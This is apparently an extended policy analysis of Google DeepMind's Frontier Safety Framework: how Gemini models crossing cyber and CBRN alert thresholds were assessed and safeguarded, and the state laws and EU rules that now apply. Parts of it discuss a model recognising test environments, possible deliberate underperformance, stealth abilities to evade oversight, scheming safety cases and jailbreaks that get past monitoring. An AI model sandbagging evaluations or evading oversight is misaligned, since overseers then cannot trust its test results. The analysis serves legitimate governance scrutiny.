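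Outside readers have tended to place the duty at the critical level. The GovAI member wrote that the earlier versions tied their requirements for safeguards "primarily" to critical levels. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies describes capability thresholds as the points at which abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations", but this describes the industry in general, so it is weak evidence about Google's alert thresholds. Google's own wording is stronger evidence. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called its continued cyber safeguards "a precautionary measure", which suggests that its rules did not already require them.

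### The case that safeguards must follow

On the safeguards reading, an alert obliges Google to protect the model as well as to plan. This reading starts from Google's duty to apply the plan. Google also says that safeguards are central to most plans, and it describes a milder response only for models still far from the critical level. A model close to that level should therefore get safeguards.

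The word "most" is a problem for this argument because it means that Google's sentence doesn't promise safeguards after any particular alert. Google would contradict the sentence if alert after alert produced no safeguards, but one such alert would prove little.

The purpose of the safety buffer also suggests that protective action must follow an alert. Without such action, a model could pass the critical level unprotected and unnoticed, and the buffer would have achieved nothing.

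This goes too far, because a warning is useful even if the company only prepares in response. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that starts at the alert may have them ready by the time a later model reaches the critical level. Whether preparation is enough depends on how a model might reach that level.

One route is for Google to train a more capable version of the model. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, a material gain in ability leads to a new assessment, so Google should learn of the problem before it releases that model, and preparation is enough. The other route is for people outside Google to get more out of a model that is already public by giving it better software and tools. Google tries to allow for this by testing its models with such tools, and in version 2.0 of the framework it referred to "a growing number of possible post-training enhancements". But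 because there is no new model to release, Google's release process need not prompt a new test, and only safeguards already in place will help.

The argument from purpose is therefore strong for a model in public use and much weaker for one still inside the company. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in public use when Google disclosed its alert. The version 3.1 glossary, which refers to future models, covers only the route where preparation is enough.

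### How far each version supports each reading

Version 1.0 strongly supports the safeguards reading. Google promised appropriate safeguards in one sentence and provided for their absence in another.

Version 2.0 supports it moderately. The most natural interpretation is that the duty depends on the assessment. If Google judges the model close to the critical level, it should apply safeguards unless it has an unusual reason not to, and if it judges the model far from that level, it may test further. Either way, the governance bodies must have approved a plan. To show a substantive breach by Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, a critic would need evidence that Google considered the model close to the level and left it without suitable safeguards. A missing or unapproved plan would be a procedural breach.

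Version 3.0 supports the two readings almost equally. The rule that a model below every critical level is acceptable favours the planning reading. But Google also wrote in its outline of the assessment that it determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a critical level and, if so, whether the model needs further safeguards. "Will meet" includes models that have not yet reached the level. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that the assessment's purpose includes determining whether extra safeguards "are appropriate before reaching" the critical levels. Under this wording, Google must consider extra safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, but it may decide that they aren't needed.

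Version 3.1 leans towards the planning reading. It drops the words "will meet", describes response plans as being for future models, and states that Google may choose its specific safeguards when a model reaches a critical or tracked level. However, the main text does not fully agree with the glossary, because it still has Google analysing the risk from the model that triggered the alert and expecting most plans to centre on safeguards. If response plans concerned only future models, it would be hard to see why Google should check whether the current model's risks "remain acceptable" before moving the threshold.

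### When Google cannot rule out the critical level

Both readings assume Google knows the model is below the critical level, but Google's tests may not establish that. A model might do well on every exercise short of a real attack, or experts might disagree about how much its answers would help a novice. Google had this problem with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. At first, it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons.

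The framework does not settle what Google must do after an inconclusive assessment. Version 3.0 covers an assessment that "indicates no CCL is reached" (critical capability level) and one that indicates the model has reached a CCL. An inconclusive assessment fits neither description. A lawyer for Google could argue that the duties wait for a positive finding, since they apply to models "reaching" the level. A critic could argue that a model is acceptable only if the assessment indicates that it is below the level, which an inconclusive assessment does not do.

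Google DeepMind said in its November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro report that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and will "mitigate accordingly". It also builds in a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat modelling.

This rule is better because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose specialists see a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) that a model could help a novice build a weapon. If Google adds safeguards now, there is a four-in-five chance that it spends money and blocks some legitimate questions unnecessarily. If it waits for proof, there is a one-in-five chance that it gives the public an unprotected model that can help cause mass casualties. The rule also gives Google a reason to replace a saturated test, because without better evidence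 it has to treat the model as though it might be at the level.

The phrase "mitigate accordingly" does not specify how much Google must do. It could mean everything Google does for a model at the critical level, including the safety case and the review before release, or only some safeguards, in proportion to the doubt. The wording favours the fuller reading, because the designation would have little point if Google then treated the model like any other below the level. However, the report does not mention a safety case in connection with this rule. The rule is also missing from version 3.0 of the framework, and Google did not add it to version 3.1 five months later. It is therefore a public statement of how Google applies the framework, not a provision of the framework.

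Google also decides for itself when it has ruled a level out, and outsiders may find flaws in its argument. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. They found new concerns that "materially affect the scope of the safety case". They also warned that developers who write their own safety cases are open to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. A developer that must rule out a critical level before a launch it wants to make faces the same risks. External review would reduce them, but Google does not require it at this point.

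For risks from models that act against their overseers, Google has largely avoided the difficulty of doubtful cases by making uncertainty enough to meet the definition. A model reaches the relevant level if, given its abilities and without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The definitions for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks require that the model "provides" uplift, so the separate rule about doubtful cases matters most for those risks.

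### Tracked capability levels

In version 3.1, Google added two tracked capability levels for abilities that risk "significant but not severe" harm. A model reaches the CBRN weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that cause such harm. The critical level for CBRN weapons covers the same people and kind of help, but the harm must be severe.

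When a model reaches the CBRN tracked level, Google has duties that an alert alone does not create. It must develop safeguards against the dangerous ability, test how well they hold up and carry out a *residual risk assessment*, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. It may release the model outside the company only after a governance body has found that remaining risk acceptable. The main difference at a critical level is that Google must also add a safety case. Google also recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights of a model at the critical level, which includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but it recommends no fixed security level for a model at a tracked level.

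The other tracked level is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. Google took the definition almost word for word from a critical level in version 3.0, and reclassifying it as a tracked level made the rule stronger. In version 3.0 the level was "illustrative only", and Google attached no conditions for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1 Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk use of the model inside the company. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without further safeguards, it must add them, for example by monitoring the model's written reasoning.

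Tracked levels and alert thresholds are both below critical levels, but only a tracked level describes an ability that is dangerous even if the model is not about to improve.

Even so, most models that reach the CBRN alert threshold should also be at the CBRN tracked level, because a model just short of helping people cause severe harm can probably help the same people cause significant harm. Google would then have to apply safeguards and review the remaining risk before release, whichever reading of the alert is right.

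This is an inference from the definitions, since Google does not describe how the two marks relate, and it could be wrong in a particular case. A model might set off the alert by scoring high on biology questions without giving anyone practical help, or it might help with a rare route to a catastrophe but be of little use for smaller attacks. Google has also not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, a gap the GovAI member criticised. Without that definition, outsiders cannot check whether Google has placed a model in the right tier.

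### Cyberattacks have no lower tier

Version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyberattacks. A model can therefore reach the cyber alert threshold, fall short of the critical level and still count as acceptable to deploy, with no required review of the remaining risk. The dispute over alerts thus continues for cyberattacks, where it began, and for harmful manipulation, which also has a critical level but no tracked one.

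The omission is surprising because by April 2026 Google had reported cyber alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, whereas it had found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google wrote that it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops, but it gave no reason for starting without one for cyberattacks, and it had not added one by October. The table of contents of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists assessments against both a critical and a tracked level for CBRN weapons, but only against a critical level for cybersecurity.

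The new tier also makes the safeguards reading harder to defend for cyberattacks. When Google wanted safeguards and a review before the critical level, it wrote a rule that plainly requires them. If an alert already required both, the CBRN tracked level would be partly redundant. Supporters of the safeguards reading can answer that a tracked level deals with present harm and an alert with harm that may soon follow. That explains why Google might want both, but not why it stated the duty that follows an alert so much less clearly.

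The table lists the duties under version 3.1 of the framework for a new model that Google plans to release to the general public. The row on doubtful cases adds the rule from the Gemini 3 Pro report.

| What Google has found | Safeguards | Review of remaining risk before release | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber alert threshold reached, critical level ruled out | Disputed | No | No |
| CBRN alert threshold and tracked level reached, critical level ruled out | Yes | Yes | No |
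| Cyber critical level not ruled out | Yes, "accordingly" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Critical level for CBRN or cyber reached | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What rivals do

Google's duties also depend to some extent on other companies. The broadest exception was in version 2.0, where Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Read literally, this allowed Google to set aside any part of the framework, including response plans, if its competitors had nothing comparable. There is no sign that Google relied on this clause for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it tested under the framework. Google removed the clause from version 3.0, making the later versions stricter in that respect. It still points out, correctly, that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer applies them, but this does not release Google from any of its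 commitments.

Version 3.0 also widened a narrower exception. In version 2.0, Google could relax its recommended security for a model no more capable than others already widely available, provided that those others had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 replaced that condition and now requires only that the other models be publicly available and have weaker security. Google can therefore cite a competitor's weaker security as a reason to relax its own, even if the competitor's model has contributed to severe risks.

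Version 3.0 also extended the comparison to release decisions. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has similar abilities and less effective safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Version 3.1 applies the same reasoning to tracked levels.

The reasoning has some merit, because if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a refusal by Gemini will prevent few attacks, and heavy restrictions may mainly hinder legitimate users. But it works badly when several companies use it at once. If two companies have equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change little while the other stayed available. Neither then has a reason to act, although the risk would fall sharply if both did. A second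 model also gives an attacker another chance when the first one refuses or its developer closes the account.

Google wrote these comparisons for models that have reached a critical or tracked level, but they could also affect what follows an alert. Version 3.1 allows Google to move an alert threshold only if the risks from the model "remain acceptable", and it does not define that phrase separately for alerts. If the usual factors apply, Google could treat a rival's poorly protected model as a reason to raise its own cyber alert threshold, as long as it also judged its own model to be far from the critical level.

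## What Google did when its models reached alert thresholds

For each alert that Google described in detail between May 2025 and August 2026, it eventually had safeguards in place against the relevant danger, as one would expect under the safeguards reading of the framework. But Google usually called these safeguards precautionary, and it could have adopted them even if it thought the framework required only a plan. Its conduct is therefore better evidence of how well it protected each model than of what it thought the framework required. The cases differ mainly in when Google introduced the safeguards and how much it published about whether they worked.

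### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first cyber alert

By the summer of 2025, Google had said it planned to respond to the cyber alert by testing its models more often and speeding up its work on safeguards against cyberattacks. More frequent testing widens the safety buffer without moving the threshold, because a model has less time to improve between tests. Faster work makes the safeguards more likely to be ready when a later model needs them. Both steps prepare for a more capable successor, but neither adds protection to a model the public is already using.

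Google DeepMind went further in the Deep Think card of 1 August 2025, writing that it had "deployed mitigations" for the cyber alert and was still testing more often. It did not name the mitigations or say when it deployed them, or whether they applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as the new model. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for 129 days.

No published evidence shows that Google had a safeguard aimed specifically at cyberattacks in place on 25 March. The model did have the ordinary protections of the Gemini family, whose content policies prohibit instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Such policies might stop a crude request for malware, but they are less suited to requests that look like routine security work, such as finding a weakness in a program, because defenders make the same requests every day.

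A critic could argue that this was a substantive breach, since Google itself thought that a revision within months might reach the critical level. But that remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because every alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google also had some reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level, since it still failed half of the hard challenges. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported having confirmed that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think had reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

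The release therefore fits the planning reading, and the case for a substantive breach is weak. It is harder to judge whether Google followed its own procedure. Version 2.0 required governance bodies to approve the response plan. In the Deep Think card, Google described its Responsibility and Safety Council's review of the CBRN safeguards but did not mention any approval of the cyber plan.

### The evidence on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

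Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores several possible answers to a problem in parallel. Its abilities differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro's that Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on it. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, but Google could not tell whether it had also reached the critical level. Under version 2.0, a model reaches that level if it significantly helps a poorly resourced person with "dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) and so substantially increases the person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

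The simplest evidence came from three sets of multiple-choice questions written outside Google. One was an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, that test measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology procedures, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Google ran each set 100 times, shuffling the order of the answers so that a tendency to pick the first option would not distort the score. Deep Think outscored the best earlier Gemini model on every set.

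Google treats this kind of knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score only removes one reason for confidence. Google documented its question sets fairly well for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed the reports on that model, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against a reporting standard called STREAM, and judged all three comparatively detailed for their time.

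Specialists also graded Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a layperson might ask, while others required a PhD and years of experience. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models, and some of its answers were precise enough to act on, but it did not consistently help with every bottleneck. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google left the assessment of chemical weapons risks to its outside testers.

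Google based the alert mainly on a red-teaming exercise. Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through selected attack scenarios, looking at everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google then asked them how much the model would improve the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process.

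The experts gave different estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which is unsurprising because such attacks have few precedents. This variation makes any estimate of uplift less certain. Google published the general conclusion but no figures.

Independent testers had not finished their own evaluations when Google released Deep Think. Their interim results suggested some increase in ability. The model planned better and sometimes gave usable technical help, but it also made occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice, so a novice following its instructions might fail without knowing why.

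Judging whether a model had reached the critical level was hard because a weapons attack requires success at every stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has five stages and a novice has a 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing the attack is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 780. The novice is now four times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. Under version 2.0, Google had to decide whether an increase like this was a "substantial increase in ability".

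### How Google protected Deep Think

When Google released Deep Think on 1 August, it treated the model as if it had reached the critical level. The capability tests had measured the model without its new safeguards, so the results describe what a user might get if the safeguards failed completely.

Google DeepMind described four kinds of protection. It used training and filtering to stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, and it limited how many requests a user could make. An automated system checked usage for signs of misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, read the prompts and responses it flagged. Google could close the accounts of serious offenders. Red teams kept trying to get around the safeguards, and Google used their findings to improve them.

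The monitoring ran "offline", after the model had answered. Google could therefore use slower and more powerful methods, but the monitoring could not block the first harmful answer. Google argued that building a CBRN weapon takes a long time and requires many exchanges with the model, so Google would have many chances to catch an attacker.

If, for example, monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful exchange, an attacker who needs 100 of them has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping every time. But the chances may not be independent. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the system misses can use it again, and one who spreads the questions over many accounts may look harmless on each. Google's red teams therefore looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many different requests, as well as ones that work on a single request.

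Google set out its full argument in an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Version 2.0 required this procedure for a model at the critical level. Google published a list of the safeguards and an outline of the reasoning behind them, but not how many harmful requests got past the safeguards, how many jailbreaks its red teams found or how much risk it thought remained.

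To prevent misuse, Google withheld the threat models it had used in its evaluations. This was justified because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker, but the same reason applies much less to an overall failure rate. Google published a safety case about scheming, which outsiders later tested, but it kept the safety case for Deep Think internal, so outsiders could not test it.

Google did not need to raise the security level for the model's weights because it had already aligned its measures with the level the framework called for, level 2 of a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. RAND designed level 2 to stop opportunistic attempts by most professional attackers, so it would offer limited protection against a determined state.

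Deep Think was also more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro in general use. Google's automated tests found that it violated the company's content rules less often in text conversations, but its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9% lower because it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google did not attribute this to the CBRN safeguards in particular.

This is the clearest case in 2025 of Google putting protection before release. But it is weak evidence for the safeguards reading, because Google's doubt about whether the model had reached the critical level is enough to explain its actions. The cyber alert on the same model is a better test, since Google had ruled out the critical level there. Google again reported that it had deployed safeguards, which fits the safeguards reading, but it described them in only one sentence, and the card's section on mitigations covers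 only CBRN weapons.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the new CBRN definition

Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, in November 2025, and Google released it with safeguards. Google DeepMind better explained what these safeguards were meant to block and allow. Google wanted the model to withhold anything that would help with an attack "in a concrete way" but to answer in general terms or give information found in a textbook. On cybersecurity, the model was allowed to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities. It could also answer general questions about attack techniques if they involved no specific target and the information was easy to find online.

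Google judged that the safeguards would "substantially reduce the risk posed" by the model's cyber abilities. It reported that internal and external red teams tested the safeguards continually, but it did not publish the results. Outsiders knew more than before about what the safeguards were meant to do but still had little evidence of how well they worked.

The CBRN result was more surprising because Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August, but Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach it in November. Google also reported that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. It did not publish the analysis or say which definition of the level it had used.

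Google had changed the definition in version 3.0 of the framework, which it published 52 days after the Deep Think card.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Kind of help | Significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Uplift in "reference scenarios", the attack scenarios Google uses for assessment |
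| Result | A "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The new definition is broader in one respect, because it includes people with medium resources. It is harder to say whether the change to the result makes the definition stricter or looser, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, how many people attempt one and how much damage a successful attack would do.

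In the earlier example, the model raised a novice's chance of success from about 1 in 3,100 to about 1 in 780. If ten people attempted the attack over a decade and a success would kill 10,000 people, the model would add about 96 expected deaths. With only one attempt, it would add about 10. The model gives each attacker the same help in both cases, so a judgement about expected harm depends partly on assumptions about the world outside the model.

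### Whether Google moved the yardstick

The charge against Google is that it redefined the CBRN level soon after a model came close to it, and that the next major model then passed. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the multiple-choice questions make the charge more plausible, because it received a lower classification than Deep Think despite knowing at least as much about the subjects tested. It did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biology research, and improved notably on Deep Think at planning how to clone DNA. Its virology score did not change significantly.

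Google defends the change by saying that its old method mainly assessed "model capability in isolation", whereas the new one estimates real-world harm. A model can supply a lot of information without making an attack more likely, for example if that information is already easy to find. The new definition is a better statement of what a critical level should measure, because the framework exists to prevent harm.

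Evidence also suggests that the change of definition does not explain the whole difference. Experts red-teamed both models, and Google compared each model's help with what an attacker could get from the web. The experts estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process. With Gemini 3 Pro, they found "minimal uplift" in all four domains, and most of the benefit in three of them came from saving time. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. These findings would have counted in Google's favour under the old definition too.

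Deep Think's parallel reasoning may explain the difference by making it better at planning an attack, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored well on factual questions. Google may also have used different experts or scenarios. For Gemini 3 Pro, it gave the experts a short summary of what an attacker could learn from the internet alone at each stage, and a stronger baseline makes a model look less helpful. Running both models through the same exercise and judging them under both definitions would be the most direct way to settle the question, but Google published no such comparison.

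Google's best argument for the new approach is that written tests are poor proxies for physical work. Laboratory procedures require tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, so a model can describe a procedure correctly to someone who still can't carry it out. This is why Google cited the Panoplia Laboratories trial, in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models.

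The trial supports the general approach better than it supports the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Google gave no figures from the preliminary results, and the trial used an older Gemini model in a single biological scenario. The new definition also covers people with medium resources, who might include a trained scientist. A trial of this kind provides little evidence about radiological or nuclear weapons.

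Google had a good reason to change the definition, and there is little evidence that it did so to avoid an alert. But the new definition is harder for outsiders to check, because it relies on estimates of harm that Google itself considers highly uncertain. Under the old definition, an independent expert could at least have tried to judge how much a model helped with a laboratory procedure. Checking the new one also requires Google's scenarios and its assumptions about attackers, which Google has mostly kept private.

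For users, the reclassification changed little at first. Google continued to apply CBRN safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro, again as a precaution. It also described version 3.0 as an effort to address severe risks "before CCLs [critical capability levels] are reached". This is consistent with Google wanting to apply safeguards early without being obliged to. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold and was clearly below the critical level, so it did not need a CBRN response plan or a safety case for the model.

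### The Flash models of 2025 and 2026

Google did not repeat the full tests for every later model. Gemini 3 Flash is a faster, cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, refers readers to the Pro model's assessment. The framework allows this if the later model is not materially more capable. By July 2026, Google had "recently strengthened" its safeguards against severe risks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The statement appears under known limitations, where Google also acknowledged that it was still working on resistance to jailbreaks.

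Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card dated 13 August, reports that the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but neither of the critical levels. Google assessed it under version 3.1, which kept the approach based on expected harm. Models could therefore still set off the alert under the new approach, and one from Google's cheaper line did so nine months after Gemini 3 Pro had not. This weakens the charge that Google had made the problem disappear by redefining it.

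On average, the experts who red-teamed the model for CBRN risks found a modest uplift over what they could get from the web. But some obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested, so Google decided that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. It ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence" because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

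In effect, Google used the best results to trigger the alert and the average to rule out the critical level. Using the best results suits an early warning, for the same reason that Google counts a hacking challenge as solved after a single success. Using the average is more debatable, because it is a fair guide to what a typical attacker would get from the model, but much of the danger comes from the attackers who are best at using it. The need for steering is a stronger argument for ruling out the critical level, because most people with few resources would not know which details to ask for.

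Google also ruled out the lower, tracked capability level. This is unexpected, since the definitions suggest that a model at the CBRN alert threshold should usually be at the tracked level too. Google explained that Gemini 3.7 Flash lacks the "nuanced expert knowledge and actionable depth" needed to complete the attack scenarios the company considers most important.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that the experts got usable information for both complete scenarios. Both can be true if the experts supplied the missing knowledge themselves, or if other scenarios mattered for the tracked level. But a group with medium resources might be able to recruit such an expert. A verdict that the model had reached the tracked level would have required a review of the remaining risk before release.

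Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against both CBRN and cyber misuse. This again satisfies the safeguards reading, although Google did not say the alerts required the update. It also published a separate framework report, which it had not done for the first cyber alert. For the next model, Google went back to relying on an earlier assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September, cites the tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash and reports no meaningful new capabilities.

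Google also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly recognise when it was in a testing environment, though it could not get round the restrictions there. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform on it, so the evidence must include checks for this.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 and reported cyber safeguards months later. With Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu presented as a model for coding, business work and cyber defence, it strengthened the safeguards before the public release. It gave Argon only to selected defenders on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public 13 days later.

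*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the defenders received Argon through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Giving defenders a head start makes sense because the same ability could help an attacker break into a hospital, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders repair before the public release.

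Thirteen days is a short head start, because organisations often take much longer to install a fix once it is written. The vetted defenders used Argon without the usual cyber guardrails, so Google had to rely on choosing them carefully to protect the public. Someone who stole a defender's account could have gained access to a more dangerous version of the model than the public ever received.

In its October report, Google lists this "trusted access" among its safety and security mitigations, alongside training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. In the CBRN chapter, Google considers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, the problem that Gemini 3.7 Flash had made more pressing.

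The report also gives safeguards much more space than Google gave them for earlier models. An eight-page chapter separates two ways they can fail. "Coverage" tests measure whether safeguards catch the range of harmful requests they are meant to catch. "Adversarial robustness" tests measure how well they withstand users who try to get round them, and include a method for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Google ran coverage tests for cyberattacks and all CBRN weapons, and robustness tests for cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. For Deep Think, it had listed its safeguards on about two pages, without test results.

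Google also examined whether Argon was speeding up AI research, a risk with critical levels separate from those for cyber and CBRN. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The finding matters for the whole alert system because faster research would shorten the time between a model reaching an alert threshold and a successor reaching the critical level.

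How much of this the framework required depends on what Google could rule out. If Google had ruled out both critical levels and the CBRN tracked level, its only remaining duty would have been the disputed one that follows an alert. It could then have released Argon to everyone on the first day and treated the safeguards as a precaution, as it had with Gemini 3 Pro. If Google could not rule out a critical level, its November 2025 promise to "mitigate accordingly" would have left it much less free to release the model before the safeguards were ready.

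Google's conduct looks more like the second case. It delayed Argon's public release even though the framework no longer mentioned such a hold. It had also held back Deep Think when it was unsure about the CBRN level.

If Google treated the defenders' early access as a low-risk deployment under version 3.1, and so skipped the full assessment, a governance body first had to accept the remaining risk from a model without the usual cyber guardrails. Because their safeguards were so different, the defenders' version and the public version needed separate justifications.

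### The responses compared

| Model | Alert or assessment | Safeguards | Evidence Google published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Cyber alert | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards; cyber safeguards reported by August | Test scores, but no list or test results for the cyber safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber alert; CBRN alert, with the critical level not ruled out at release | CBRN filters, monitoring, account closures and red-teaming before release; unspecified cyber safeguards | Test results and a description of the CBRN safeguards; the safety case stayed internal |
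| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber alert; no CBRN alert under the new definition | Cyber and CBRN safeguards at release, as a precaution | A separate framework report, without test results for the safeguards |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Cyber and CBRN alerts; critical and tracked levels ruled out | Updated cyber and CBRN safeguards at release | Reasons for each verdict in the model card, and a separate framework report |
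| Gemini 4 Argon (September and October 2026) | Assessed against the cyber critical level and the CBRN critical and tracked levels | Vetted defenders first, without the usual cyber guardrails; public release 13 days later with strengthened safeguards | A report of more than ninety pages, with a chapter on tests of the safeguards |

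## What the law now requires of releases and published frameworks

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, no regulator or court could enforce the pledges its critics cited, including the Seoul commitments. California and the European Union (EU) have since adopted binding rules. The release could not have broken these rules because they did not yet apply, but they would apply to a similar release now.

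### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold Google far exceeds.

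*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or build into other software. The only exception is access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company that gives AISI a model to test has not deployed it. The definition does not mention payment, general availability or labels.

A developer must publish a *transparency report* on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model card with the required content is enough. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removed.

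These rules give the UK parliamentarians part of what they wanted from Google. A company must now publish its safety results by a deadline and disclose how far outsiders were involved. But it doesn't have to name the testers, date their work or state whether a government was among them. SB 53 also requires only a summary of the results, and Google gave only a brief one for its framework tests in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

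SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which some critics of the parliamentarians' letter thought posed most of the risk. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The most important duty for the dispute over alert thresholds is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including thresholds and safeguards, but the company sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model reaches them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims.

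A company that doesn't follow its own framework, fails to publish a required report or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely tracks SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

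### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries this risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

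Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The deadline applies to models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and probably Deep Think, which Google released one day before the cut-off.

The duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market, which the European Commission takes to mean first making it available there. They apply whether the company charges for the model or gives it away. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions.

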